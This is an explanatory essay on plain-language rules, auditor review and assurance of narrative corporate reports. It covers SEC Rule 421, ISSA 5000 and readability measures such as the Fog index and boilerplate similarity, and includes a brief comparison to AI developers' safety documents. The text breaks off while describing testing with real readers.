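# Plain-language rules and outside assurance for corporate reports, and what they suggest for AI safety documents

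## Narrative corporate reports and three ways of regulating them

Companies that raise money from the public must describe themselves in writing. They publish financial statements (the income statement, balance sheet, cash flow statement and their notes) and narrative disclosure, the prose in which managers explain what the company does, what could go wrong and why the year turned out as it did. The prose takes up a large share of the pages. An independent auditor examines the financial statements and gives an opinion on them, but the prose gets much lighter outside scrutiny. Regulators have tried several ways of making it trustworthy.

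### The main kinds of report

A prospectus is the document a company gives investors when it offers securities, such as shares or bonds, for sale. In the United States, it forms the first part of a registration statement, which the company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the securities regulator. The SEC's *What is a Registration Statement?* (2024) describes the prospectus as a "selling" document that the company must deliver to everyone who is offered or buys the securities. The company writes it, usually with its lawyers and the banks managing the sale. The prospectus must describe the company's business, finances, risks and management. It must also include audited financial statements, but the audit opinion does not cover the prose around them.

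A US company whose securities trade publicly normally files an annual report with the SEC on Form 10-K, which shareholders, lenders, analysts and anyone else can read. The SEC's Office of Investor Education and Advocacy explains the form in *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*. The report covers topics in a set order, with the business and its risk factors near the front. Management's discussion and analysis comes later, where managers explain the company's results and condition in their own words, followed by the audited financial statements. At large companies the auditor also reports on internal controls over financial reporting, the checks a company runs to keep its accounts right. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must certify that the whole filing is accurate and complete. SEC staff review filings and send comments, but the agency does not vouch for what companies write.

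"Annual report" is a looser term. In the United States it can mean the 10-K or a separate, often glossier publication that companies send to shareholders before the board election, though some companies just send the 10-K. In Britain the annual report is the main yearly document, and the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 720 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) defines it by its purpose of informing owners about the company's operations and results. Managers or directors prepare it. It contains or accompanies the financial statements and the auditor's report, and usually also covers the outlook, the risks and how the board runs the company. Auditors call everything in it except the financial statements and their own report "other information".

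A sustainability report covers matters such as climate, working conditions and human rights. Managers write it for two groups of readers: people concerned about the company's effects on the world, and investors and lenders concerned about how these matters affect the company. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international standards for auditors, distinguishes these groups in *Sustainability Assurance ISSA 5000*. GRI's *Why report?* promotes a widely used set of reporting standards aimed at the first group. The audit of the financial statements does not cover a separate sustainability report, but a company may hire someone to review it, and some laws require a review. The European Union recently cut the number of companies that must report. Regulation Tomorrow's *Omnibus I CSRD and CS3D simplification* (2026) gives the new thresholds for EU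 firms as more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual net turnover. DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* reports that the amending directive entered into force on 18 March 2026.

### How true prose can mislead

The people who write these documents know more about the company than their readers do, and they gain from a favourable reading because it helps the company sell shares or borrow more cheaply.

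Boilerplate is generic wording that is copied from document to document and reveals little about the company that uses it. Suppose a chemical company's largest plant failed a safety inspection last year, and the company lists among its risks that its plants "may from time to time fall short of applicable safety standards". The statement is true, but a reader who knew about the inspection would see what the company had left out. Other readers would pass over it, because any chemical company could print it.

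Companies can also hide a fact in long, complex reports, although they may pay more to borrow if they do. In *Does Readability of Financial Disclosures Affect the Bond Market?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Samuel Bonsall and Brian Miller examined 3,659 corporate bond issues made between 1994 and 2014. Companies with less readable annual reports had worse credit ratings and higher borrowing costs, and the two main rating agencies disagreed about them more often. They estimated that a company that improved its readability from the 75th percentile of the sample to the middle would save about $440,000 a year on an average bond of $430 million, or roughly a tenth of a percentage point of interest. Higher borrowing costs weaken the incentive to write obscurely, at least where professional lenders read the reports. The correlation alone doesn't prove that unclear writing raises those costs, since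 a company in trouble may write less clearly and also pay more interest for reasons unrelated to its wording.

US law already forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements in a 10-K, or from omitting material information that readers need to avoid being misled by the rest. Information is material if it is important enough that it could change a reader's decision. Under the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), this means there is a "substantial likelihood that a reasonable person would consider it important". Under the Supreme Court's test, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would have thought that it significantly altered the "total mix" of information available.

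Accountants had long used a cruder test, treating errors of less than 5 percent as immaterial. The SEC's staff accepted that test only as a first step. An overstatement of 4 percent can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a change in the trend of earnings or triggers a manager's bonus.

Percentages don't help with the chemical company's sentence because it contains no numbers. Someone has to judge whether a reasonable investor would want to know about the inspection, and a company employee makes that judgement first. Sustainability reporting complicates this because GRI uses "material" for the topics that reflect an organization's most significant impacts, including those on human rights. Pollution of a river could be material in GRI's sense even if it wouldn't affect any investor's decision.

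### Three remedies, from wording to evidence

The most limited remedy is a rule on form, which governs how a company writes but doesn't address what it knows. The best-known example is the SEC's plain English rule, which sets writing principles for the front part of a prospectus. The SEC's *Plain English Disclosure* (1998) explains the rule to companies. The chemical company could satisfy these principles by writing "Our plants may fail safety inspections". That sentence is short, active and concrete, but the reader learns nothing about last year's inspections. A demanding official might ask for something more specific, but the official works mainly from the company's own draft and has no inspection letters to compare it with.

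An auditor may well have such a file, because auditing the accounts means seeing contracts, board minutes and correspondence with regulators. Auditing standards also require the auditor to read the other information. If the audit papers include a fine for the failed inspection, the auditor has grounds to object to the sentence. If they do not, the sentence will probably pass, because the auditor has no duty to look further. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees auditors of US public companies. Under its *AS 2710 ARM Amendment*, in effect from 2017, the auditor has "no obligation to perform any procedures to corroborate other information". The IAASB's *At a Glance* (2015) confirms that auditors working under the international standard do not obtain assurance on other information either. The international and UK standards also exclude prospectuses.

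A separate assurance engagement goes furthest. An independent party collects evidence about the narrative itself, tests the information against stated criteria, and publishes a conclusion. If the criteria required a company to report failed inspections, the reviewer would ask for the inspection records, and the company's vague sentence would count as a misstatement. That term covers omitted or obscured information in the international standard for this work, reissued as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025). If the criteria did not mention inspections, the reviewer would have a much weaker case.

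| Remedy | Who acts | What they test | What they publish | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on form (US prospectus) | The company follows the rule; SEC staff may review the filing | Clarity of wording and layout | The prospectus, with no grade for clarity | Staff send comments; the SEC can refuse to bring forward the date on which the registration takes effect |
| Duty to read (UK annual report) | The auditor of the financial statements | Consistency with the accounts, with the auditor's knowledge from the audit and with legal requirements | A section of the auditor's report, stating that there is nothing to report or describing the misstatement | The auditor asks managers and then the board for a correction; if they refuse, the auditor describes the misstatement publicly or withdraws |
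| Assurance engagement (sustainability report) | An independent assurance provider | The information against stated criteria, using evidence | An assurance report with a conclusion | The provider qualifies the conclusion, gives an adverse one, declines to give one or withdraws |

The sanctions differ. The SEC can hold up a sale, which costs a company money within days. Auditors and assurance providers mostly rely on publicity, though a US auditor can also withhold the audit report from the document, which is a serious threat because a 10-K must contain audited financial statements.

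### The parties to an assurance engagement and the two levels of assurance

An assurance engagement typically has three parties, which the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) calls the responsible party, the users and the practitioner in its guidance *Three party relationship*. For a sustainability report, the responsible party is the company that prepares it. The users are the people who rely on it, such as investors. The practitioner is the assurance provider, who may be an accountant or another independent reviewer. Either the company or the users may hire the provider. When the company does, it pays its own reviewer, so the provider's independence needs particular care.

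A provider also needs to picture a typical user to tell whether the criteria are suitable, meaning definite enough for different reviewers to judge the same information similarly. The IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) adds that suitable criteria should lead to information that is relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable.

Providers give one of two levels of assurance. The higher level, reasonable assurance, is the one used in a financial audit. The provider gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, which gives high assurance but not a guarantee. The provider then states the conclusion as a positive opinion. The model wording in the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) begins, "In our opinion, the accompanying Sustainability Report is fairly presented, in all material respects".

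Limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance, and its conclusion is phrased in the negative. The provider writes that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the report "is not fairly presented, in all material respects". This wording would be out of place on the cover of a prospectus, where the plain English rule bars multiple negatives. But the negatives serve a purpose, because the provider has done less work and is reporting only that it found no material problem in doing it. For the chemical company's inspections, a provider giving limited assurance might ask managers how they count failures and compare the total with the previous year's. To give reasonable assurance, the provider would probably also check the records of individual plants.

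The amount of work involved in limited assurance varies a good deal. ISSA 5000 sets a low minimum: the provider must judge that the engagement is likely to raise users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential". A limited assurance report therefore needs a summary of the work, and a reader who skips it can easily assume that the provider did more. The IAASB noted in January 2025 that some investors, accustomed to audited accounts, may expect the same confidence in sustainability information. It also reported that most jurisdictions moving to mandatory assurance were starting at the limited level and planned to move to a higher level later. The EU has since abandoned that plan. Mondaq's *The Omnibus saga comes to an end for now* reports that the European Commission must still adopt standards for limited assurance but no longer has to adopt them for reasonable assurance, a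 change meant to spare companies cost and complexity.

### AI documents that raise the same question

AI developers also publish prose about the risks of their own products, and they too know more than their readers and gain from a favourable reading. A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and managing severe risks from its models. A system card is published with a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A risk report is a developer's published assessment of how much danger its models pose at a given time, with the reasoning behind it. Unlike the prose of a 10-K, these documents do not accompany audited figures, so the auditor's duty to read has no direct counterpart. A reviewer would first need something reliable to compare the prose with.

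## Writing a prospectus under the SEC's plain English rule

People complained about prospectuses long before the plain English rule. In 1951 the law professor Louis Loss named readability as one of the basic problems with registering securities. The Wheat Report, a 1969 review of US disclosure policy, found that prospectuses contained unnecessary information and were often too long or complex for the average investor to follow. The SEC began requiring clear, concise and understandable prospectuses in 1982, with little effect. According to the SEC, its chairman told Congress in 1991 that he had yet to meet anyone who "can understand all of the disclosures" in certain partnership deals.

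In 1996 the SEC started a pilot programme that gave companies a faster review if they volunteered to write their filings in plain English. More than 75 companies had joined by the time the SEC adopted a plain English rule on 22 January 1998. It had proposed the rule in January 1997 and received 45 comment letters. The rule took effect on 1 October 1998. The SEC made plain English compulsory because years of advice had not produced widespread improvement. Its investor education office also published *A Plain English Handbook*, which gives drafters tips but has no legal force.

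### What the drafter has to do

Rule 421(d), the plain English rule itself, covers the front and back cover pages, the summary and the risk factors. The language there must "substantially" comply with six principles, which the SEC had illustrated in its 1997 proposal:

- Short sentences. The SEC suggested 25 to 30 words. Sentences of 60 to 100 words were fairly common in prospectuses at the time.
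- Definite, concrete, everyday words.
- Active voice. One company had told shareholders that their proxies "may be revoked" without saying who could revoke them. The SEC's version began "You may revoke your proxy" and gave the page with the instructions.
- Tables or bullet lists for complex material, whenever possible. The SEC turned a very long passage about defaults on a loan into a table with an "if" column and a "then" column.
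- No legal jargon or highly technical business terms. Debt that ranked "pari passu" with other debt now ranked "equally" with it.
- No multiple negatives. "No clause can become valid unless approved by both parties" became "A clause becomes valid only if both parties approve it."

Concreteness is the hardest of these, because the drafter may need more facts. In another of the SEC's examples, a company attributed its history of losses partly to "significant, non-cash accounting charges". In its rewrite, the SEC explained that the company had made ten acquisitions and was writing off part of their purchase price each year. Those facts weren't in the original sentence, so the SEC took them from the rest of the prospectus. It warned drafters that it was "not enough merely to translate information into clearer language".

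Rule 421(b) applies to the whole prospectus and is looser. The SEC requires clear, concise sections, paragraphs and sentences, with descriptive headings. Drafters must avoid legal and highly technical terminology, and they must not rely on glossaries or defined terms as their main way of explaining things. A note to the rule lists four habits to avoid:

- legalistic or overly complex presentation
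- vague boilerplate that readers could interpret in different ways
- complex passages copied from legal documents without a clear explanation
- repetition that makes the document longer but no better

Rule 421(b) does not mention the active voice or multiple negatives, so a drafter has more freedom after the risk factors.

The SEC accepts that some technical terms may be necessary to describe a business, and asks the drafter to explain each one where it first appears. The SEC's *Staff Legal Bulletin No. 7 (CF)* (1998) allows a glossary only for terms that industry experts alone understand, and only if the drafter can't explain them concisely in the text. Drafters should also avoid inventing vocabulary for the offering. A less technical description can also tell an outsider more. The bulletin compares two descriptions of what a company called Computational Systems sold. The company's annual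 report described "advanced predictive maintenance products and services", while a plain English merger document described instruments that help companies tell when their machines need repair.

Drafters also have to consider layout. The front cover must fit on one page and direct readers to the page where the risk factors begin. Companies may use pictures and charts that don't mislead, and must draw graphs to scale. The SEC stopped requiring legal warnings in capital letters, which are hard to read. Its 1997 proposal also recommended white space, lines of 50 to 70 characters and personal pronouns, though the SEC left the pronouns out of the rule. The proposal cited a 1996 Berkshire Hathaway prospectus. On its cover, Warren Buffett and Charles Munger gave warnings under their own names and asked investors to ignore anyone who called the warnings boilerplate.

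### A risk factor rewritten

Suppose the chemical company with the failed inspection is now selling shares, and its lawyers send over this draft:

> *Safety inspections.* Our facilities are subject to inspection under safety laws. If an inspection finds deficiencies at a facility, we may not correct them by the required deadline. Operations there may then be suspended, customers may end their supply agreements, and we may incur material costs.

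A plain English version might read:

> *The state could close our largest plant if we miss a 30 September repair deadline.* Last year state inspectors found 31 corroded pressure valves at our Milford plant. We have replaced 12 of them. The plant makes 40 percent of the products we sell. If we miss the deadline:
>
> - the state can close the plant until we finish the work;
> - we would lose about $3 million in sales each week the plant is closed; and
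> - our two largest customers could cancel their contracts.

| Original | Rewrite | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence of 59 words | Short sentences and a list | Short sentences |
| "deficiencies", "the affected facility", "material costs" | 31 corroded valves, the Milford plant, $3 million a week | Definite, concrete, everyday words |
| "operations at the affected facility may be suspended" | "the state can close the plant" | Active voice |
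| Consequences run together at the end of the sentence | Three bullets | Bullet lists for complex material |
| "the period prescribed therefor" | "deadline" | No legal jargon |
| "no assurance", "will not remain uncorrected" | "if we miss the deadline" | No multiple negatives |
| "Regulatory Matters" | A heading that states the risk | Item 503(c), the SEC's content rule for risk factors |
| "The Company" | "we", "our" | SEC advice, outside the rule |

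The rewrite is about 80 words long and the original is about 60. The extra length is acceptable because SEC staff told companies to aim for clarity and never to cut substance for brevity.

A good editor could make most of these changes using only the draft. To add the concrete details, someone has to ask the plant manager how many valves are left and read the customers' contracts.

Item 503(c), which the SEC amended at the same time, also requires companies to leave out risks that could apply to any issuer and to explain how each risk affects them specifically. The lawyers' draft might just meet the first requirement, since a software company could not use it, but it fails the second. In this example, the rule on content helps the reader at least as much as the rules on style.

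### What the SEC dropped

The SEC's 1997 proposal went further than the final rule and would have made companies list their risks in order of importance. The SEC also asked the public whether to limit the risk section to, say, eight risks or two pages, and the summary to three, four or five pages. After reading the comments, it adopted neither the ranking requirement nor the limits. It said disclosure should focus on communicating clearly, and that companies needed flexibility to write a summary that suited the offering.

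In 1997 the SEC had worried that plain English alone would not stop companies from listing many general risks, and the decision not to require ranking left that problem unsolved. Under the final rule, a company could publish 40 readable risk factors and put the Milford plant at number 33. Ranking would have made managers say which risks worried them most, which is information that clear wording can't supply.

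Readers still had some protection. Item 503(c) called for a concise, logical discussion of "the most significant factors", and courts could treat a disclosure as misleading if the company had buried material information, for example in a footnote or an appendix. But the SEC described that doctrine narrowly, and a clearly headed risk factor in the middle of a long list would probably not count as buried.

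### How the SEC enforces the rule

A company can't complete its sale until the registration statement takes effect, and it usually asks the SEC to bring that date forward to suit its financing schedule. The SEC calls this acceleration. Under Rule 461, the SEC may refuse if the company has not made a "bona fide effort" to make the prospectus reasonably concise and readable and to follow Rule 421(d). Because the rule requires an effort, a company that tries hard and still writes a few bad sentences should pass.

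Most of the pressure to write plainly comes earlier, in comment letters. According to the SEC staff bulletin, the official who reviews a registration statement also checks whether it is in plain English and puts any plain-English comments in the same letter as the others. Officials read for clarity and generally don't correct grammar. They may also review some filings only for plain English, depending on their workload.

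Critics expected the change to Rule 461 to delay offerings. The SEC called the concern unfounded, saying staff would keep resolving comments with companies as they always had.

The SEC can get a company to change its documents just by threatening to refuse acceleration, because the company can't sell its shares until its registration takes effect. Paul Atkins, the current SEC chair, described a case from 2012 in a speech published as *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*. The investment firm Carlyle wanted to go public with a clause that sent shareholder disputes to arbitration. SEC staff told the firm that its registration would not take effect while the clause remained, and Carlyle removed it. The dispute was not about plain English, and Atkins told the story as a criticism, because the SEC had never written that policy down.

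### Objections and the SEC's replies

The American Bar Association and the Securities Industry Association wanted plain English to be voluntary. They feared that companies would leave out something material while simplifying the language and that investors would then sue. They also questioned whether a company could summarize complex matters in plain English. They asked the SEC for a safe harbor, a rule shielding companies from liability for the plain English sections.

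The SEC refused, replying that the rule changed the wording of a prospectus but not the information required in it, and that courts should judge a summary together with the rest of the prospectus. Its 1997 proposal had already addressed Section 11 of the Securities Act, which makes a company strictly liable for a misleading registration statement. SEC staff had looked at the few reported cases in which courts imposed that liability and found that none of the outcomes depended on the use of legal language.

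That answers the fear that plain wording is itself dangerous. The SEC had less support for its prediction that plain English would lead to fewer lawsuits. The pilot companies it surveyed generally did not expect plain English to reduce their liability, because investors sue over what a company failed to disclose and seldom over its wording.

Other critics said legal language is more precise. Technology companies wanted to keep their technical terms, and some institutional investors wanted the exact wording of loan agreements. The SEC pointed out that companies already file their material contracts with the registration statement, where anyone can read them. A drafter who can't summarize a clause adequately puts the clause itself in the prospectus and explains it. The SEC also argued that words like "hereinafter" add no precision, and that ambiguities are easier to spot in plain prose.

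This is mostly persuasive, though one of the SEC's own rewrites loses a detail. The original sentence let a company offer notes worth up to $6,428,598,500 "or the equivalent thereof in other currencies". The plain version says the company will sell in several currencies, but not that foreign-currency notes count towards the limit at their dollar value. Most readers would guess this correctly, but a lawyer would still want it stated, which would take one short sentence.

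### What the SEC expected it to cost

A bond industry association warned that costs could rise by up to 50 percent. The SEC estimated that legal and technical writing would take about 15 percent longer. Such writing accounts for about 48 percent of the hours spent on a registration statement, so total hours would rise by about 7 percent. Each filing would take an average of 60 extra hours in the first year, which is $7,200 at $120 an hour. For the 7,531 filings companies made in 1997, the total would be about $54 million. The SEC expected the extra cost to disappear the following year as drafters gained experience.

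The SEC also expected the rule to save companies money. Pilot documents were 11 percent shorter on average, which would cut about 13 pages from a typical prospectus for a first share sale. If printing costs fell by 5 percent, a company would save $3,160 per filing, and one that filed once a year would recover its first-year cost in a little over two years.

These figures rest largely on six companies. The SEC picked nine pilot participants at random and six replied. All six had spent more time on their documents, although the SEC had reported a year earlier that pilot participants saw no increase. Four said the work took 10 percent longer, one said 15 percent, and the last said 75 percent, though its law firm said 200 percent. Even using the 75 percent figure, the average for the six is about 22 percent, well above the SEC's figure of 15 percent. The SEC also used an informal survey by the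 American Society of Corporate Secretaries, which may account for the difference.

The estimate that documents became shorter depends just as heavily on one company. The same company that had spent 75 percent more time cut its document by 35 percent. Without it, the average reduction falls from 11 percent to about 6 percent. One of the other companies found no real difference, and another thought its document had grown slightly.

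All the pilot companies were volunteers and none of those surveyed was a small business, so their experience may not have been typical. On the other hand, they had few models to copy, while later drafters would have the pilot documents. The SEC judged the benefits from its own reading of those documents and from the opinions of companies and commenters. One company said it spent 12 percent less time answering investors' questions, and another said 20 percent, which is at least indirect evidence that readers understood more. The SEC did not report a test of investors' understanding, and it left later researchers to measure whether companies followed the principles.

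### Later extensions and the rule in 2026

At first the rule applied only to prospectuses, though it could apply indirectly to an annual report. Some companies meet the prospectus requirement by referring investors to the risk factors in their Form 10-K. In their bulletin, the SEC staff told these companies that those risk factors then had to follow Rule 421(d).

In 2005 the SEC began requiring companies to disclose risk factors in annual reports and update them in quarterly ones. Atkins, then a commissioner who supported the change, recalls expecting two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". The section is now, on average, one of the longest in a 10-K. Its contents are now governed by Item 105, which still requires plain English and refers to Rule 421(d) (text reproduced by the National Law Review). A separate rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Plain English presentation of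 specified information*, requires plain English in certain other items in companies' regular reports and repeats the four habits to avoid.

The SEC (2020) tried again to control length. A company whose risk factors run to more than 15 pages must now add a summary of no more than two pages. It must also group its risks under headings and put those that could apply to any investment at the end. This last requirement brought back a little of the ordering by importance that the SEC had dropped in 1998, but companies still don't have to rank their other risks.

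Atkins said that some companies may have cut their risk factors to fewer than 15 pages, but many more kept the long version and put a summary on top. At many large companies the whole section grew. Adding a two-page summary is easy, but a lawyer who deletes a warning may regret it if the event it describes happens and investors sue. Atkins called risk factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers" and asked whether their main purpose was to inform investors or to defend the company in court.

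In February 2026 he suggested a remedy for each purpose. The SEC or the company could publish a standard list of risks that affect most businesses, such as natural disasters, and the annual report would refer to it and add only the company's own risks. Alternatively, the SEC could protect companies from liability for leaving out the effects of publicized events likely to affect most of them. This protection would be narrower than the safe harbor that commenters wanted in 1997, because it would cover only general risks. Either idea could shorten reports and so make a specific risk, such as the chemical company's valves, easier to find if the company disclosed it, but wouldn't make the company do so.

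Rule 421 is still in force. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, checked the rule's text on 14 August 2026 and lists no amendment since 2011. The rules around it may change, though. Taft's *SEC Releases Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K Disclosure Requirements* (2026) describes a review, announced in January, of Regulation S-K, which sets out most of what companies must disclose in prose, including their risk factors. The SEC wants companies to publish less information that is immaterial.

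Several proposals have followed. Baker McKenzie's *SEC proposes significant public offering reforms* (2026) reports that the SEC proposed in May to make registered offerings easier and to extend lighter disclosure requirements to most public companies. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that the SEC's November proposal to cut disclosure about executives' pay is not final and that companies should keep following the existing requirements.

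A September proposal could matter more to ordinary readers. The SEC wants to stop requiring companies to send shareholders a separate annual report, arguing that the 10-K already contains the financial information. The Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* objects that the separate report is usually easier to read. The SEC held the same view in 1982, when it encouraged companies to give investors the glossy report because the 10-K was so legalistic, according to its 1997 proposal.

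## Measuring whether a document is readable

SEC officials check for plain English by reading filings one at a time. Two officials may disagree about the same page, and no agency can read everything closely. Checking whether thousands of companies follow a rule on style requires a test that takes less work and gives the same answer each time. The easiest method is to count words and syllables. Other tests measure length, breaches of the SEC's own principles, or wording that one company has copied from another. The most laborious method is to have people read the document and answer questions about it.

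### The Fog index

In 2007 the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, complained that most companies' new explanations of executive pay were "as tough to read as a PhD dissertation". He was relying on an analysis by a Toronto consulting firm, which, according to Governance Intelligence, had applied three readability formulas to 40 companies' explanations.

One of the three was the Fog index, which Robert Gunning devised to estimate how many years of formal education someone needs to understand a text at first reading. Li (2006), in *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence*, gives the formula:

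Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

A text that averages 20 words per sentence, with 15 percent long words, scores 0.4 × (20 + 15), or 14. At 35 words per sentence and 25 percent long words, the score is 24. On Li's scale, 12 to 14 is ideal, 14 to 18 is difficult, and 18 or more is unreadable. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) calculated in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* that the median US annual report from 1996 to 2013 scored about 21.

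The Fog index is quick to compute, and Li used it to score more than 55,000 annual reports. Li's program first removed headings, tables and very short paragraphs, because the formula only makes sense for running text. But the plain English rule calls for tables and bullet lists, so this step can remove some of a careful drafter's best work.

The formula also ignores what the words mean. Suppose the chemical company with the corroded valves published this:

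> We work hard each day to keep our plants safe. Even so, things can go wrong at a chemical plant. If they do, we may have to spend more money. We may also lose sales, and our profits may fall.

The passage has 40 words in four sentences, and only "chemical" has three syllables. It scores 0.4 × (10 + 2.5), or 5, so a ten-year-old could read it. An investor would learn nothing about the company from it. Here is part of the plain English version:

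> Last year state inspectors found 31 corroded pressure valves at our Milford plant. We have replaced 12 of them. The plant makes 40 percent of the products we sell.

This passage has three sentences and 29 words, two of them long ("inspectors" and "corroded"). It scores about 6.6 if numerals count as short words. Both passages have excellent scores, but the useful one scores worse.

### Loughran and McDonald's critique

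Loughran and McDonald argued in "Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures" (*Journal of Finance*, 2014) that neither half of the formula suits company filings.

Their main objection is to the Fog score's count of long words. About 48,000 different words of three or more syllables appear in 10-Ks, but 52 of them account for over a quarter of all occurrences of such words. *Measuring Firm Complexity* (Loughran and McDonald, 2023) lists the most frequent as "financial", "company", "interest", "agreement" and "including". Anyone who reads a 10-K to make an investment would understand these words. If "company" made up 2 percent of a report's words, replacing it with "firm" would cut the Fog score by 0.8.

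They accept sentence length as a reasonable measure in principle but say it is hard to calculate in filings. For example, the Milford risk factor ends with the words "If we miss the deadline" followed by three bullets. A program that splits text only at full stops counts this list as one sentence of 39 words, while one that also splits at every bullet counts four pieces averaging about 10 words. The choice of splitting rule changes the list's Fog score by almost 12 points, more than the gap between the two worked examples above.

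Loughran and McDonald also found that investors were less uncertain about the value of companies that used more financial jargon. They define readability as communicating information relevant to a company's value, and they test it largely through share prices and analysts' forecasts. Professionals strongly influence both, so the results provide little evidence about whether a reader without financial training could follow the same report.

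A Fog score may also partly reflect how many numbers a text contains. Li found that companies with lower earnings published reports that were harder to read, though the effect was small, and suggested that managers might be hiding bad news. Researchers usually delete the numbers before scoring a text, but Siano and Wysocki (2019), in *The Primacy of Numbers in Financial and Accounting Disclosures*, counted them. They found that texts with more numbers used simpler words, even in *Wall Street Journal* articles, which company managers don't write. When they controlled for the numbers in management's discussion and analysis, most of the link between readability and profit disappeared.

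### File size

Loughran and McDonald proposed using the 10-K's file size instead. Larger files were followed by more volatile share prices, bigger earnings surprises and more disagreement among analysts. The test takes very little work, and two people measuring the same file will get the same answer, because nobody has to decide what counts as a sentence.

The original file-size measure included pictures and spreadsheets, which can make a file very large without adding any text. Researchers now usually remove these, along with the formatting code, and the size of the remaining file tracks the number of words almost perfectly. Bonsall, Leone and colleagues (2017), in *A plain English measure of financial reporting readability*, also warned researchers to understand what causes differences in file size before using it to measure readability.

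A more serious problem is that even a clean word count partly reflects how complex a company's business is. A company with businesses in 30 countries has more to explain than one with a single factory, however well it writes. Loughran and McDonald first argued that their results were not simply a by-product of complex businesses, but later accepted that file size probably captures some of that complexity too. Other measures have the same problem. *The Fog Index in Accounting Research*, a review of the field, notes that studies struggle to separate difficult language from other kinds of complexity.

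Length also depends on what regulators require. The median 10-K grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to almost 50,000 in 2013. Dyer and colleagues used software to sort the text into 150 topics and found that new accounting and SEC requirements explained most of the growth. Fair value, internal controls and risk factors accounted for nearly all of the increase. A regulator that graded companies by file size would therefore mark them down for following its own rules, and a company could improve its grade by deleting useful information.

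In a summary of their article, Loughran and McDonald urged the SEC to encourage concise writing but rejected a simple page limit. They did not expect file size to be a good measure of readability for other kinds of document, such as press releases.

### Scoring the SEC's own principles

Another approach is to count the features that the plain English rule tells drafters to use or avoid. McClane (2018), in *Regulating Substance Through Form*, did this for 2,255 prospectuses for initial public offerings. He used a program to look for features such as long sentences, passive verbs, multiple negatives, legal jargon and the superfluous words listed in the SEC's handbook.

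Long sentences are much more common than multiple negatives, so they would dominate a simple total. McClane therefore rescaled each count to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one before combining them. Suppose prospectuses average 400 long sentences, with a standard deviation of 100, and 6 multiple negatives, with a standard deviation of 3. A prospectus with 500 long sentences and 12 multiple negatives is then one standard deviation worse than average on long sentences and two on multiple negatives.

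This composite score matches the rule more closely than Fog does, and it is easy to run once someone has written the program. But it only compares a prospectus with others in the sample, so it has no natural pass mark. If a regulator recalculated the scale every year, the average would stay at zero even if every company improved. To track improvement, the regulator would have to compare new documents with those from a fixed base year.

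McClane also notes that a program can't easily tell whether a word is concrete, because that depends on context. This is a serious gap, since the empty passage about chemical plants breaks the principle of concreteness.

The Bog index is a similar score that covers features such as the active voice and hidden verbs, which are nouns used in place of verbs, as in "make a decision" for "decide". Bonsall and colleagues, who created the index, tested it in controlled experiments. Loughran and McDonald say researchers had adopted Fog in finance without first establishing that it worked for business documents.

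### Measuring copying, repetition and specificity

Boilerplate needs a separate test, because a copied sentence can follow every principle of style. McClane used cosine similarity, a common way to compare texts. The program removes numbers and common words such as "our", reduces the other words to their roots, and counts how often each one appears. It then treats each text's counts as a vector, which is an arrow with one dimension for each word, and finds the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

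similarity = (sum of the products of the two texts' counts for each word) ÷ (length of the first vector × length of the second)

The result is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions.

For example, "Our plants may fail safety inspections" and "Our stores may fail safety inspections" each have five words without "our", and they share four. The products add up to 4 and each vector has a length of √5, so the similarity is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. McClane treated sentences as near copies if they scored at least 0.7. A cutoff of 0.9 caught few sentences because lawyers usually change borrowed text a little, while 0.5 caught many that were not really alike. For whole documents, McClane compared each prospectus with others from the same industry in the previous year, since lawyers often start from a recent deal.

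The method can misclassify facts as boilerplate. "Inspectors found 31 corroded valves at Milford" and "Inspectors found 2 corroded valves at Dayton" also score 0.8, because the program has deleted the numbers. The method also counts some harmless copying, such as a standard phrase that introduces last year's profit. McClane therefore sorted the recurring sentences into topics, read the most typical ones and removed the harmless kinds from the measure. This requires human judgement, so the test is no longer fully automatic.

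Dyer and colleagues used several simpler counts:

| Measure | What the program counts | Median annual report, 1996–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Words in sentences that appear more than once in the report | 6% of words |
| Boilerplate | Words in sentences containing a four-word phrase that is extremely common across companies that year | 29% of words |
| Stickiness | Words in sentences containing an eight-word phrase from the company's previous report | 67% of words |
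| Specificity | Names of people, places and organizations, plus times and numbers | About 51 per 1,000 words |
| Hard information | Numbers, leaving out dates and section numbers | About 18 per 1,000 words |

Specificity ranks the two chemical company passages in the opposite order from the Fog index. The empty passage contains no names, times or figures, while the one about Milford has five in 29 words. But a company could raise its specificity score by listing the address of every plant, and Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that none of these counts directly measures how useful the content is.

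Stickiness also needs interpretation, because a company has no reason to reword a risk that hasn't changed. But if next year's report still says that the company has replaced 12 of the 31 valves, either the repairs have stopped or nobody has updated the sentence.

### Testing real readers

The most direct way to find out whether people understand a document is to ask them. The Center for Plain Language's *Research review finds most readability formulas outdated and overrated* describes Karen Schriver's finding that the formulas are often unreliable and invalid. She recommends usability testing instead, in which people try to use the document.

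European law already requires something like this for the leaflets in medicine packets. Companies must consult patients and send the results to the regulator. The European Commission's 2009 guideline, which the Kosovo medicines agency AKPPM (2025) republishes, describes one acceptable method:

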